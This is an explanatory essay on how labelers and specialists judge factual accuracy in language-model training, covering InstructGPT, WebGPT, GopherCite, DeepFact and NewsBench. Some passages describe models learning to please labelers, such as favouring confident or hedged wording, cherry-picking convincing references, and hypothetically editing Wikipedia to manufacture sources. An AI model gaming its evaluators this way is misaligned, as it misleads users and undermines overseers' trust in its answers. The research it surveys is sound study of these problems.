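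The average loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, so d = log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The best-fitting reward model therefore scores the false answer 0.41 points higher than the true one, with an average loss of 0.673. A reward model with the same gap in favour of the true answer would have a loss of 0.754, so training would push it towards the false one. Hiring a thousand more labelers of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 60%.

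The next stage can turn a modest majority into a near-certainty. OpenAI trained the main model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting from its starting point. Leaving aside a further term that OpenAI sometimes added, the model that does best under this objective multiplies its starting odds between two answers by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards. If it began by giving the two answers equally often and β were 1, it would give the false answer 60% of the time, as often as labelers chose it. If β were 0.1, the odds would become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and it would give the false answer 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves the model in the same direction.

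Even so, on tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labelers can catch inventions in these tasks by checking the answer against the text. The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, are harder to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but elsewhere they call the improvement small, and their smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

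InstructGPT also still accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. This is the same kind of failure as in the Clinton example. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

### Anthropic's workers

Anthropic collected similar comparisons at about the same time but chose its workers differently. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, started with workers in the United States on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of these workers had produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations with the model and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated.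 They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check than labels.

Anthropic did not select workers for agreeing with its researchers. When the researchers measured agreement afterwards, they and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. OpenAI's 72.6% is agreement among labelers, whom it had selected partly for agreeing with its researchers. Neither figure measures how often the labels were factually correct, so the higher one doesn't show that OpenAI's labels were more accurate.

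Anthropic's largest preference model (its name for a reward model) agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, in a sample of only about 320 comparisons. The result makes sense because a model trained on thousands of choices can average out individual workers' mistakes, though it will still learn any mistake that most of them make.

Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers, but it expected little fact-checking, less than OpenAI's definition of truthfulness implied. The workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered with one click. Bai and colleagues thought other techniques might be better for teaching honesty, since "a great many sources of truth are not based on human judgment".

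One of their tests shows what a reward model can learn from such data. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a search. The other claims to have searched already and says fluently that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. In fact there are 538 electors and a candidate needs 270. The preference model strongly favoured the wrong answer. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer by hand, while the preference model had trained only on text from other models, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the failure. But a labeler who doesn't check would like an answer that pretends to have looked something up.

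### Confident wording hides errors

These examples suggest that people mistake confidence for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They asked several language models to summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things, and gave them instructions about tone. One instruction was to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowd workers, who never saw these instructions, marked whether each answer contained factual errors and could use Google or Wikipedia to check. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

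| Tone instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers missed many errors in every group. More worryingly, they thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, the reverse of what the researchers found. A developer who trained on the workers' labels would reward the authoritative tone, which came with the most errors.

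The researchers' labels can be wrong too. Hosking and colleagues admit that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, and they knew what they were testing for. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. These figures exclude answers that workers marked as refusals, which were much more common under the cautious instruction, but including them did not significantly change the conclusions. Still, tone alone could explain the table only if the researchers had imagined a great many errors in the authoritative answers. It's more likely that the workers didn't check for errors. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes a pair.

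*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on fact-checking by crowd workers, also found that workers generally overestimate how truthful statements are. The problem extends to overall scores. When Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group for an overall score, more assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). In an earlier experiment, they had estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall score more than any other type of error, and far more than factual errors did. Labelers do consider accuracy. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, between 41.9% and 67.7% of labelers' written reasons, depending on the part of the dataset, contained a word such as "accurate", "wrong" or "missing". But that list of words also picks up complaints about incomplete answers, so the share of reasons about truth must be lower.

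*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a pre-registered study with 304 participants that varied how confident and how detailed an AI's answers were. Participants judged a claim before and after reading the AI's answer. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident answers also shifted how strongly people believed something, but persuaded fewer of them to change sides. So more confidence is not always more convincing, at least for people who have already committed to a view. This may not hold for a labeler who has never thought about the question and has no view to defend.

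*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) offers stronger evidence that wording matters. Its researchers added hedges only to an AI partner's incorrect messages. People's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%, and their estimates of how likely the messages were to be correct fell by 17 points. This effect is helpful if hedges mark errors, but when the system had to decide where to hedge, it also hedged some correct messages. Acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%, although the differences in that version of the experiment were not statistically significant.

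Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot. Participants trusted inaccurate advice about 2 points less than accurate advice on a 7-point scale, while a confident or tentative tone made little difference. This may be only weak evidence against Hosking and colleagues, because participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident whichever tone it used, so the study may not have varied perceived confidence enough to test its effect. The scenarios also didn't cover every combination of tone and accuracy, and no clinician checked which advice was accurate. Even so, 35.7% of participants accepted the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision, compared with 11.3% for the inaccurate advice about heartburn. That fits the idea that people notice errors mainly on subjects they know something about.

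On balance, I think it's fair to say that wording sways judgments of factuality most when people can't or don't check.

The favoured style is sometimes cautious rather than confident. OpenAI told its labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to reward hedging as a result. InstructGPT, for example, said there was no way to accurately predict what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. AI judges can also favour hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a set of comparisons labeled by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, and found 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones, even among pairs of similar length. Rewarding cautious words to correct overconfidence may therefore change only the style of a model's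 answers.

Reward models can also exaggerate the preferences of the people they learn from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that the models favored jargon and vague statements more than the judges did.

### Several notions of truth at once

Some critics argue that InstructGPT's training mixes conflicting philosophical theories of truth, and that the model presents the mixture in one confident voice. Pretraining favours whatever many people have written, which resembles the theory that truth is what people agree on. Predicting the most natural continuation of a text favours claims that fit with what came before, as in the theory that truth is coherence. Labelers who reject an answer because it contradicts what they know about the world are relying on correspondence with reality. Labelers who reward the most useful answer come close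 to the pragmatic theory that truth is what works.

Separating what truth is from how people find out about it can answer much of this. A doctor who reads a thermometer, questions the patient and asks a colleague is using one definition of fever and three ways to check for it. Similarly, a developer can keep to one definition of truth and treat wide agreement and consistency as fallible evidence that a claim is true. OpenAI defines a truthful answer as one with accurate information, which is an ordinary correspondence view.

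The critics have a stronger case when they say that a few people's decisions shaped what counted as true. Ouyang and colleagues largely agree. They say InstructGPT was trained to match the preferences of both its labelers and the researchers, because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room.

The objection is strongest for usefulness, which is a separate goal rather than evidence of truth. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so extra helpfulness can offset a false claim without the score showing it. OpenAI had labelers mark separately, yes or no, whether an answer contained made-up information. It used those marks to evaluate the models but trained the reward model on the rankings.

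## WebGPT and GopherCite: raters who check quotations instead of facts

InstructGPT's labelers could catch invented details in a summary because they had the original text beside it. For an open question, such as how much paracetamol a toddler can take, they had nothing to compare the answer with. WebGPT and GopherCite, two projects from the same period, addressed this by having the model find a passage on the Web and quote it with its answer. Labelers then judged whether the passage supported the answer, rather than whether the answer was true.

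Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) explain in *WebGPT* why they ask labelers whether a quoted passage supports a claim instead of whether the claim is true. A claim can be technical, subjective or vague, and checking it often takes expertise even with a search engine. Comparing it with a passage is much easier, and clear instructions for that task are easier to write, so labelers should agree more often. Wikipedia similarly asks editors to rely on published sources instead of their own beliefs.

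### WebGPT: labelers rate the sources

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a text-only browser. The model could search with Bing, open links, scroll, and quote extracts, which the browser stored with the page's title and domain name. It then wrote an answer from the extracts. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Fifty-six contractors, most of them with degrees, provided about 6,200 demonstrations of answering questions with the browser and about 21,500 comparisons of two answers.

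Comparing two answers took about ten minutes. In the full procedure, labelers rated how trustworthy each source was and marked how well the evidence supported each claim. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. OpenAI did not require labelers to do their own research. At the end they chose the better answer overall, and they had to consider first whether either answer contained unsupported information.

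OpenAI used little of this detail to train the model. For most of the project, labelers had to complete the whole procedure only one time in ten, and the reward model was trained only on their final choice. Training it to predict some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve its accuracy. A labeler who distrusted a source could therefore influence the model only by preferring the other answer.

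The labelers agreed with one another about which answer was better 73% of the time, about the same as for InstructGPT (72.6%), so there is no sign that adding quotations raised agreement on that choice. The figure doesn't cover their judgments of whether the quotations supported the answers, so it is not a fair test of whether that narrower question raises agreement.

Labelers preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A new group, who saw the model's answers without citations, preferred them to Reddit's highest-voted answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of the model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Some failures came from bad sources. For example, when asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that "you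 can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

### GopherCite: labelers take the source as given

DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built a similar system called GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). The model read pages from Google Search and wrote a short answer followed by one quotation. A program made sure that the quotation matched the page word for word, so labelers only had to decide whether the quotation supported the answer.

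The labelers lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. DeepMind collected training data only from labelers who had agreed with its researchers on at least 85% of test items. In its instructions, DeepMind warned them that the answers came from an "untrustworthy" model, told them not to use outside tools such as Google, and asked them to assume that Wikipedia, the source of the quotations in that task, was always correct. They saw the title of the page but not its address.

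Labelers marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They marked it as unsupported if they needed any further information or happened to know that it was false. That last rule sensibly avoids training a model on known falsehoods, but it brings the labeler's own knowledge back into the judgment. A pharmacist and a layperson who both follow the instructions can therefore label the same answer and quotation differently.

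Labelers found 80% of the best system's answers to 115 factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to 121 questions that called for explanations. The rates rose to 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the roughly one third of questions with the lowest reward model scores. Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence scored 83.5% on the factual questions.

The researchers also paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article. Labelers accepted only 3.5% of these pairs, so they were evidently judging the quotation. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) points out that an answer can be correct even when its citations do not support it.

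### A supported answer that would harm a child

The opposite case, an answer that is supported but not true, is more dangerous. Menick and colleagues evaluated one set of GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA questions in two ways. Labelers who saw the quotations found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. Labelers who saw the answers without quotations, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, judged only 22.4% truthful. So at least 36.9% of all the answers, or more than three in five of the supported ones, were supported but not rated truthful. The rate would be much lower on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA is designed to draw out false answers. Still, the original Gopher model, which gave no evidence, was truthful 31.0% of the time, although its answers were less often informative.

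For example, GopherCite answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. It also answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Labelers' comments suggest that they knew these answers weren't literally true. Requiring a quotation made the problem worse. Few pages explain that Red Bull doesn't give people wings, so a model with the right answer has little to quote.

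Ordinary knowledge is enough to catch those errors, but not this one. Suppose the model recommends the higher dose, 350 milligrams, to the parent of the 14-kilogram child, but now quotes a page titled "Fever in Children" that says, "Give 25 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram of body weight." The program confirms that the quotation is on the page. The labeler sees that the page is about the right drug and the right patients, multiplies 14 by 25, and gets 350. She correctly marks the answer as supported, but the dose is still far above the safe 210 milligrams.

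Someone still has to judge whether this page is a good authority on children's doses. GopherCite's labelers did not have to make that judgment, while WebGPT's had to make it from little more than a title, a domain name and an extract. WebGPT's labelers were like Goldman's novice, except that they were choosing between publishers instead of experts. A publisher at least has a name they could look up, but OpenAI did not ask them to.

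### Selective quotation

Even a labeler who can recognise a good source sees only the evidence the model selects. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", whether or not those references fairly represent the evidence. Menick and colleagues describe a study that looks convincing until the reader learns that several other teams failed to replicate it. They also found that their models sometimes quoted misleading evidence from authoritative sources, so restricting the model to good sources would not be enough to prevent the problem.

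The choice of which page to quote can matter a lot. Suppose a search returns ten pages about a dose, and each has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of repeating a common wrong figure. A page picked at random is right 90% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten has the wrong figure is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. So a model that starts with the wrong figure and then looks for a quotation to support it will find one about two times in three. GopherCite wrote its answer before its quotation, though its input included the search results when it wrote both.

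A model can also quote selectively within a page. GopherCite's labelers and reward model were given the quotation without the surrounding text, so neither could detect a retraction in the next sentence. Nakano and colleagues consider a worse possibility, that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. WebGPT could not do this because it could only send searches and follow links.

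OpenAI wrote in its WebGPT announcement that citing sources would eventually not be enough to judge accuracy, because a capable model would choose whatever sources people found convincing. Both teams proposed debate as a remedy, in which a second model looks for evidence against the answer. The labeler would then see the study and the failed replications together. Deciding between them might still take expertise, but she would at least know that the evidence conflicted.

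### Three labelers and a recorded passage

AI judges now do much of this work. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), which covered 45 systems that answer questions from documents, notes that earlier research had relied on AI judges even though nobody knew whether they could replace people. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) includes the instructions for one such judge, which describe it as "an expert fact-checker evaluating factual accuracy" and ask it to give a 1 if the cited page supports the facts in a text and a 0 if it doesn't. The judge doesn't have to consider whether the page is right, so its score measures only whether the page supports the text, though the instructions call this factual accuracy.

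People still provide the labels for testing AI fact-checkers. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) tested them on 1,913 claims from AI models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional labelers compared each claim with up to ten Web pages. They marked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or left it unsettled, and recorded the deciding passage. The three judgments together took about nine minutes and cost about $7.50 per claim. Since the answers contained 11.3 claims on average, checking a whole answer cost about $85.

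Two more people then relabeled 50 of the claims using the same passages. Both sets of labels matched the originals on 94% of them. This is strong evidence that the original labelers read the passages correctly, but it isn't evidence that they had the right passages, because the relabelers did not repeat the search.

The labels depended heavily on that search. An AI model wrote one query per claim, and a program kept up to ten results from a list of 1,397 permitted domains. The labelers read the pages in order and stopped at the first one that settled the claim, so they could miss a later page that contradicted it. If only one of the three labelers found evidence, the label followed that labeler's judgment. Some claims were negative, for example that Japan's weather agency had not made a certain announcement. Labelers marked such a claim as supported if none of the pages mentioned the event,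 which left no passage for anyone to recheck.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) did test the search. Its dataset contains 4,568 claims that fact-checking organisations had already investigated. One labeler gathered evidence for each claim, using the published fact-check as a guide, and gave a verdict. Another gave a verdict from the recorded evidence alone. If the two disagreed, new labelers repeated both steps, and the researchers discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. Every claim in the dataset therefore passed a check much like the one Niwa and colleagues ran on 50 claims.

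When new labelers searched for evidence again for 100 of these claims, their verdicts agreed with the originals at a kappa of 0.619. This version of kappa treats the four possible verdicts as equally likely by chance, so the raw agreement was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.619, or about 71%. The search can't account for the whole gap between 94% and 71%, because the claims, labelers and sets of labels also differed. *Ev2R* (2024) offers a closer comparison. Labelers who were given evidence for AVeriTeC claims reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.732, while the repeated search scored 0.503 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure.

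Two people can find different evidence and still reach the same verdict. Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, had two labelers look for research on medical claims from Twitter. In a trial with ten claims, the two agreed on every verdict, but they relied on the same document for only 29% of the claims they marked as supported. In the main study, they found no usable evidence for 447 of 1,448 claims. They gave up after three minutes of refining a search, and they were confident that evidence existed for about a fifth of the 447, so some of these "unverifiable" claims were probably just hard to look up.

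### Who carries the burden of judgment

Non-experts can usually judge correctly whether a passage supports a claim, which is the best argument for asking them to. GopherCite's labelers rejected nearly all of the random sentences. Wührl and colleagues found in a small test that labels from medical experts and laypeople did not differ substantially in reliability. By contrast, Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most of the factual errors they were asked to find, and the DeepFact study found that even specialists do poorly at this without help. Recording the passage also lets someone with more expertise find out later why a label was wrong.

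Judging whether a passage supports a claim can still be hard. A passage reporting that a drug "may reduce" pain does not justify the claim that the drug reduces pain. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) examines this problem by keeping a cited passage fixed while making the claim stronger. But a careful reader can learn to notice these differences without studying medicine.

The more serious objection is that whoever chooses the sources now makes the hardest judgment, and in these projects the labelers mostly didn't choose them.

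| Project | Who found the evidence | Who judged the sources |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | The model, using Bing | Labelers, from the title, domain and extract |
| GopherCite | Google Search and the model | Nobody; the researchers left this for later work |
| Niwa and colleagues | Google, with a query written by a model | The researchers, through a list of permitted domains |

Moving the judgment from claims to sources could still be an improvement, because a developer has far fewer sources to assess and can publish its list for experts to criticise. Niwa and colleagues relied on what Goldman calls meta-experts, permitting only domains that some outside institution had vetted. These included the sites of government bodies, universities, members of the Japanese newspaper association and listed companies, as well as sites that Japanese Wikipedia repeatedly cites on certain topics.

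But the list approves whole domains, so a ministry's outdated page counts as much as its current one. It also accepts companies' statements about their own products, though Goldman would advise a novice to consider the company's interests. Menick and colleagues doubted that any list could cover every claim that matters. Niwa and colleagues' labelers left 29% of claims unsettled, even though they had pages to read for almost every claim.

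It therefore seems right to ask non-expert labelers whether a source supports a claim, as long as the developer doesn't treat their answers as judgments of whether the claim is true. Someone else has to take responsibility for the sources, and someone has to look for contrary evidence. Non-experts can help with that search. AVeriTeC, for instance, has a separate label for claims with conflicting evidence or cherry-picked facts, which labelers gave to 6% to 8% of claims.

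## DeepFact and NewsBench: specialists judging factual claims

A paediatric pharmacist is a more obvious choice than a crowd worker to judge whether a page about children's fevers gives the right dose. AI developers increasingly pay for such expertise. Recruiters now offer lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and platforms such as Mercor also place doctors and engineers with AI laboratories. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). The article attributes the demand to a worry that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable.

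A licence or a list of publications is some evidence of expertise, as Goldman allowed, but it doesn't show how often its holder is right about the claims in an AI model's answer. Two research teams have tried to measure how well specialists judge such claims. One hid claims with known answers among the ordinary ones, and the other compared specialists' labels with one another.

### Doctoral students check reports in their own fields

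Deep research systems are AI agents that search the Web and write long reports with references. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard one can take hours to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) wanted to test AI programs that check these reports. They needed correct labels to score the programs against, so they first tested whether specialists could supply them.

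DeepFact recruited doctoral students who had published as first authors and reviewed papers in their area. It preferred students to professors because senior researchers in a pilot had often paid less attention to fine details. Checkers in the pilot also worked more slowly and made more mistakes when a report covered a neighbouring branch of language-model research instead of their own. A second checker with a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

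Each student therefore wrote six research questions on topics close to their own publications. Deep research systems from OpenAI and Google, and a third built on the open model Qwen, answered two questions each. The student then picked the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The main test set has 15 reports from five fields, including public health and control theory, so there were probably only five specialists. They earned about $30 an hour but received full payment only if they passed a hidden quality check.

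The students labeled about 40 claims per report. The sample was weighted toward claims that mattered to the report's argument and claims that an AI checker flagged as suspicious. A claim counted as supported only if sources backed every part of it and no equally credible source contradicted it. The students' task was more demanding than that of GopherCite's labelers, because the students had to consider the wider literature instead of one quotation.

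About a quarter of the items were hidden checks, to which the researchers already knew the answers. Most were errors the researchers had planted by altering a sentence in a report. In one sentence, they swapped two research teams credited with different findings about antibiotic resistance in soil. In another, they changed the share of bacterial cells with resistance genes from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In a third, they changed perseverance from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. The remaining checks were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that the researchers had confirmed were supported by the cited source.

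Planting errors is a clever way for novices to test experts. Someone who knows no soil science can make the swap, compare the altered sentence with the papers, and see that it misreports the two teams. This avoids much of the regress of needing experts to choose the experts who set the answers.

The specialists reported high confidence but got only 60.8% of the known-answer claims right. A month later, the researchers showed them the claims and explained how each one was made. The specialists then agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers, so the low score doesn't seem to come from a faulty test.

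Many of these errors probably had little to do with lack of knowledge. A soil scientist may know a great deal about antibiotic resistance without remembering which of two papers reported which result. To notice that the results have been swapped, she has to open both papers, and she has to do similar checks for dozens of claims. In the pilot, people concentrated well on the first few claims and then got worse.

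### What 60.8% does and doesn't measure

Of the 143 known-answer claims in the main test set, 120 were planted errors and 23 were sound. Someone who called every claim unsupported without reading it would have scored 83.9%, far above the specialists.

The test mostly measured how well the specialists caught planted errors, since 120 of the 143 claims contained one. They judged 87 claims correctly overall, so they caught between 64 of the errors (53%), if they recognised all 23 sound claims, and 87 (73%), if they recognised none.

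Ordinary claims are more often sound. Of the test claims that the researchers hadn't altered, 73% were supported, even though the sample favoured suspicious ones. Specialists who recognised every sound claim and caught 53% of errors would judge about 87% of such claims correctly (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.53). Their real accuracy could be much lower, since nobody knows how many sound claims they rejected. The 60.8% figure is good evidence that specialists miss many subtle errors, which is a serious problem if a developer hired them to find errors, but it doesn't estimate how often their labels are correct in ordinary use.

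### How the audits work

Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure that they call Audit-then-Score, in which AI agents challenge the specialists' labels:

1. A specialist labels each claim and briefly explains why. These labels form the first version of the benchmark, the set of claims and answers used to score AI fact-checkers.
2. An AI agent searches for evidence on the same claims and reaches its own verdicts.
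3. Where the agent disagrees with the current label, it submits its verdict and its evidence.
4. An auditor, in this case the same specialist, compares the two explanations and accepts the agent's verdict if its evidence is stronger.
5. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the researchers score the agent against that version.

After their unaided round, the specialists went through three rounds of audits, each with a stronger agent. The first was a general-purpose agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The second was DeepFact-Eval, the team's own fact-checker, on the same model, and the third was DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. The specialists didn't know how good the agents were, and the researchers warned them that both the agents' verdicts and the specialists' own contained errors.

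Accuracy on the known-answer claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The three audits together took about half as much of the specialists' time as the unaided round, partly because there was less to dispute each time. In a simulation where the specialists audited a random three quarters of the disputes, final accuracy was still 89.5%, but it fell to 76.2% when they audited only a quarter.

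An audit is easier than labeling from scratch because the agent has already searched, so the specialist can concentrate on which explanation is better. In the unaided round, specialists had to find the evidence themselves before judging it. People checking AVeriTeC's claims also agreed more when they didn't have to search.

### Did the specialists or the agents improve the labels?

A developer deciding whether to pay for specialists needs to know how much of the gain came from them. Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of the known-answer claims for one round, which seems to be the first because the totals match its 80.4%. Converted from percentages into numbers of claims, it looks like this:

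| Before the audit | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist right, agent right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 115 |

The specialists did more than copy the agent. If they had accepted its verdict every time, they would have been right about 104 claims, or 72.7%, instead of 115. They accepted 80% of the agent's correct challenges (32 of 40) and 17% of its wrong ones (4 of 23). They were therefore 4.6 times as likely to accept a correct challenge as a wrong one (Goldman's ratio), so their acceptance adds evidence that the challenge is right.

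The table also shows a weakness of the procedure. Nobody corrected any of the 16 errors that the specialist and the agent shared. Audits start from disagreement, so a shared error can survive until a better agent challenges it.

Some of the gain may also have come from the specialists growing more suspicious after seeing an agent challenge their labels. Since 84% of the known-answer claims were planted errors, an auditor who always sided with whoever said "unsupported" would decide most disputes correctly without weighing any evidence. The table doesn't separate planted errors from sound claims, so it can't rule this out. Even at the final score of 90.9%, or 130 claims correct, the specialists could have rejected 13 of the 23 sound claims. The study also had no group that took a second look without an agent's help, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from looking again.

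Better agents clearly contributed to the rise between the first audit and the last. When Huang and colleagues had AI agents audit each other, every pairing did better than the audited agent did alone, and a weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong agent auditing a weak one. They conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does, and that the benchmark improves only if stronger agents find more evidence. On that reading, much of the rise came from agents searching better.

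This helps a developer who only wants better labels, but it makes the labels less independent of the systems they are supposed to test. DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 agreed with the benchmark on 83.4% of claims, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. But evidence from DeepFact-Eval had helped settle the benchmark's labels, while the rival had no chance to influence them. The researchers recognise that repeated updates could fit a benchmark to an agent's tendencies. They plan to have specialists audit the benchmark again whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

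DeepFact-Eval also found likely errors in an older set of expert labels. For a dataset called ExpertQA, specialists had rated claims from AI answers on a scale from definitely correct to definitely incorrect. The researchers sampled 200 claims from the two ends of the scale, and the agent's verdict differed from the expert label on 90. After the researchers set aside 14 sentences that made no checkable claim, new specialists relabeled 30 of the others without seeing the original labels or the agent's verdicts. Their labels matched the agent's verdicts on 28. The new specialists could use AI tools, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the agent, and ExpertQA's labels came without explanations that they could weigh.

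### NewsBench puts the standards in writing

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on what specialists should look for. It tests how well AI models answer questions about politics and current events, using two tiers of experts. In the first tier, senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders set the standards and settle difficult cases. In the second, specialists in particular subjects, such as an investigative journalist with decades on one beat, apply those standards to the models' answers.

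The researchers interviewed the senior experts about how they judge political information, turned the results into written guidelines, and revised them until the specialists applied them consistently. For factual claims, they had second-tier specialists with fact-checking experience develop the standard. At least two specialists then labeled each item in a separate test set, and a senior expert decided the gold label when they disagreed. The researchers then tuned AI judges to apply the same guidelines and compared their verdicts with the gold labels.

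The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the experts and the AI judges' F1 score for each question. F1 combines the share of a judge's verdicts that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and a perfect judge scores 1. The version used here gives every category equal weight.

| Question | Alpha among experts | AI judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source is this? | 0.83 | 0.75 |
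| Is a state in control of the outlet? | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| If not, which way does it lean? | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Is the claim true? | 0.39 | 0.69 |

Writing the standards down seems to have helped the experts agree on source types. On an earlier set, alpha for source type rose from 0.74 with the first draft of the guidelines to 0.82 with the revised version. The experts sorted each source into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and could usually do so from features that anyone can learn to recognise.

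High agreement among specialists doesn't show that the standard they apply is right. The guidelines classify Al Jazeera as editorially compromised by state control but treat the BBC and Deutsche Welle as independent despite their state funding. Specialists who follow the guidelines will agree about Al Jazeera whether or not that classification is correct. Wikipedia volunteers also rate outlets, but they argue about such decisions in public.

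A good source doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, either. Wilde and colleagues tested four models in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score for its sources, 81.5 out of 100, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, scored 74.3 for sources, and 91.1% of its answers were free of false claims. An AI judge that ran partly on GPT-5.5 decided which claims were false. It could search the web, but it may still have missed errors that it shared with ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's lead may be smaller than it looks.

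### Why experts disagreed about truth

The experts agreed far less about whether claims were true. According to Wilde and colleagues, the experts mostly agreed on the facts but used different thresholds for calling a claim true. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two specialists can read the same speeches and votes and still disagree about whether they amount to "most states".

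Alpha, like kappa, can be lower when false claims are rare. False claims are uncommon in NewsBench's full dataset, so the researchers built the test set to contain 20% unsupported claims. At that share, an alpha of 0.39 means two experts gave the same label about 80% of the time.

A simple model shows how much difference rarity makes. Suppose each expert independently marks 75% of the false claims as false, along with 10% of the true ones. The experts' skill stays the same, but alpha changes with the share of false claims:

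| Share of claims that are false | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 81% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 78% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.43 |

With an ordinary sample of claims, NewsBench's alpha might have been much lower. But the model also suggests that rarity explains little of the gap between 0.39 and 0.83, since alpha would rise only to 0.43 even with equal numbers of true and false claims. Having just two categories doesn't explain it either, because neutrality was also a yes-or-no question and reached 0.72.

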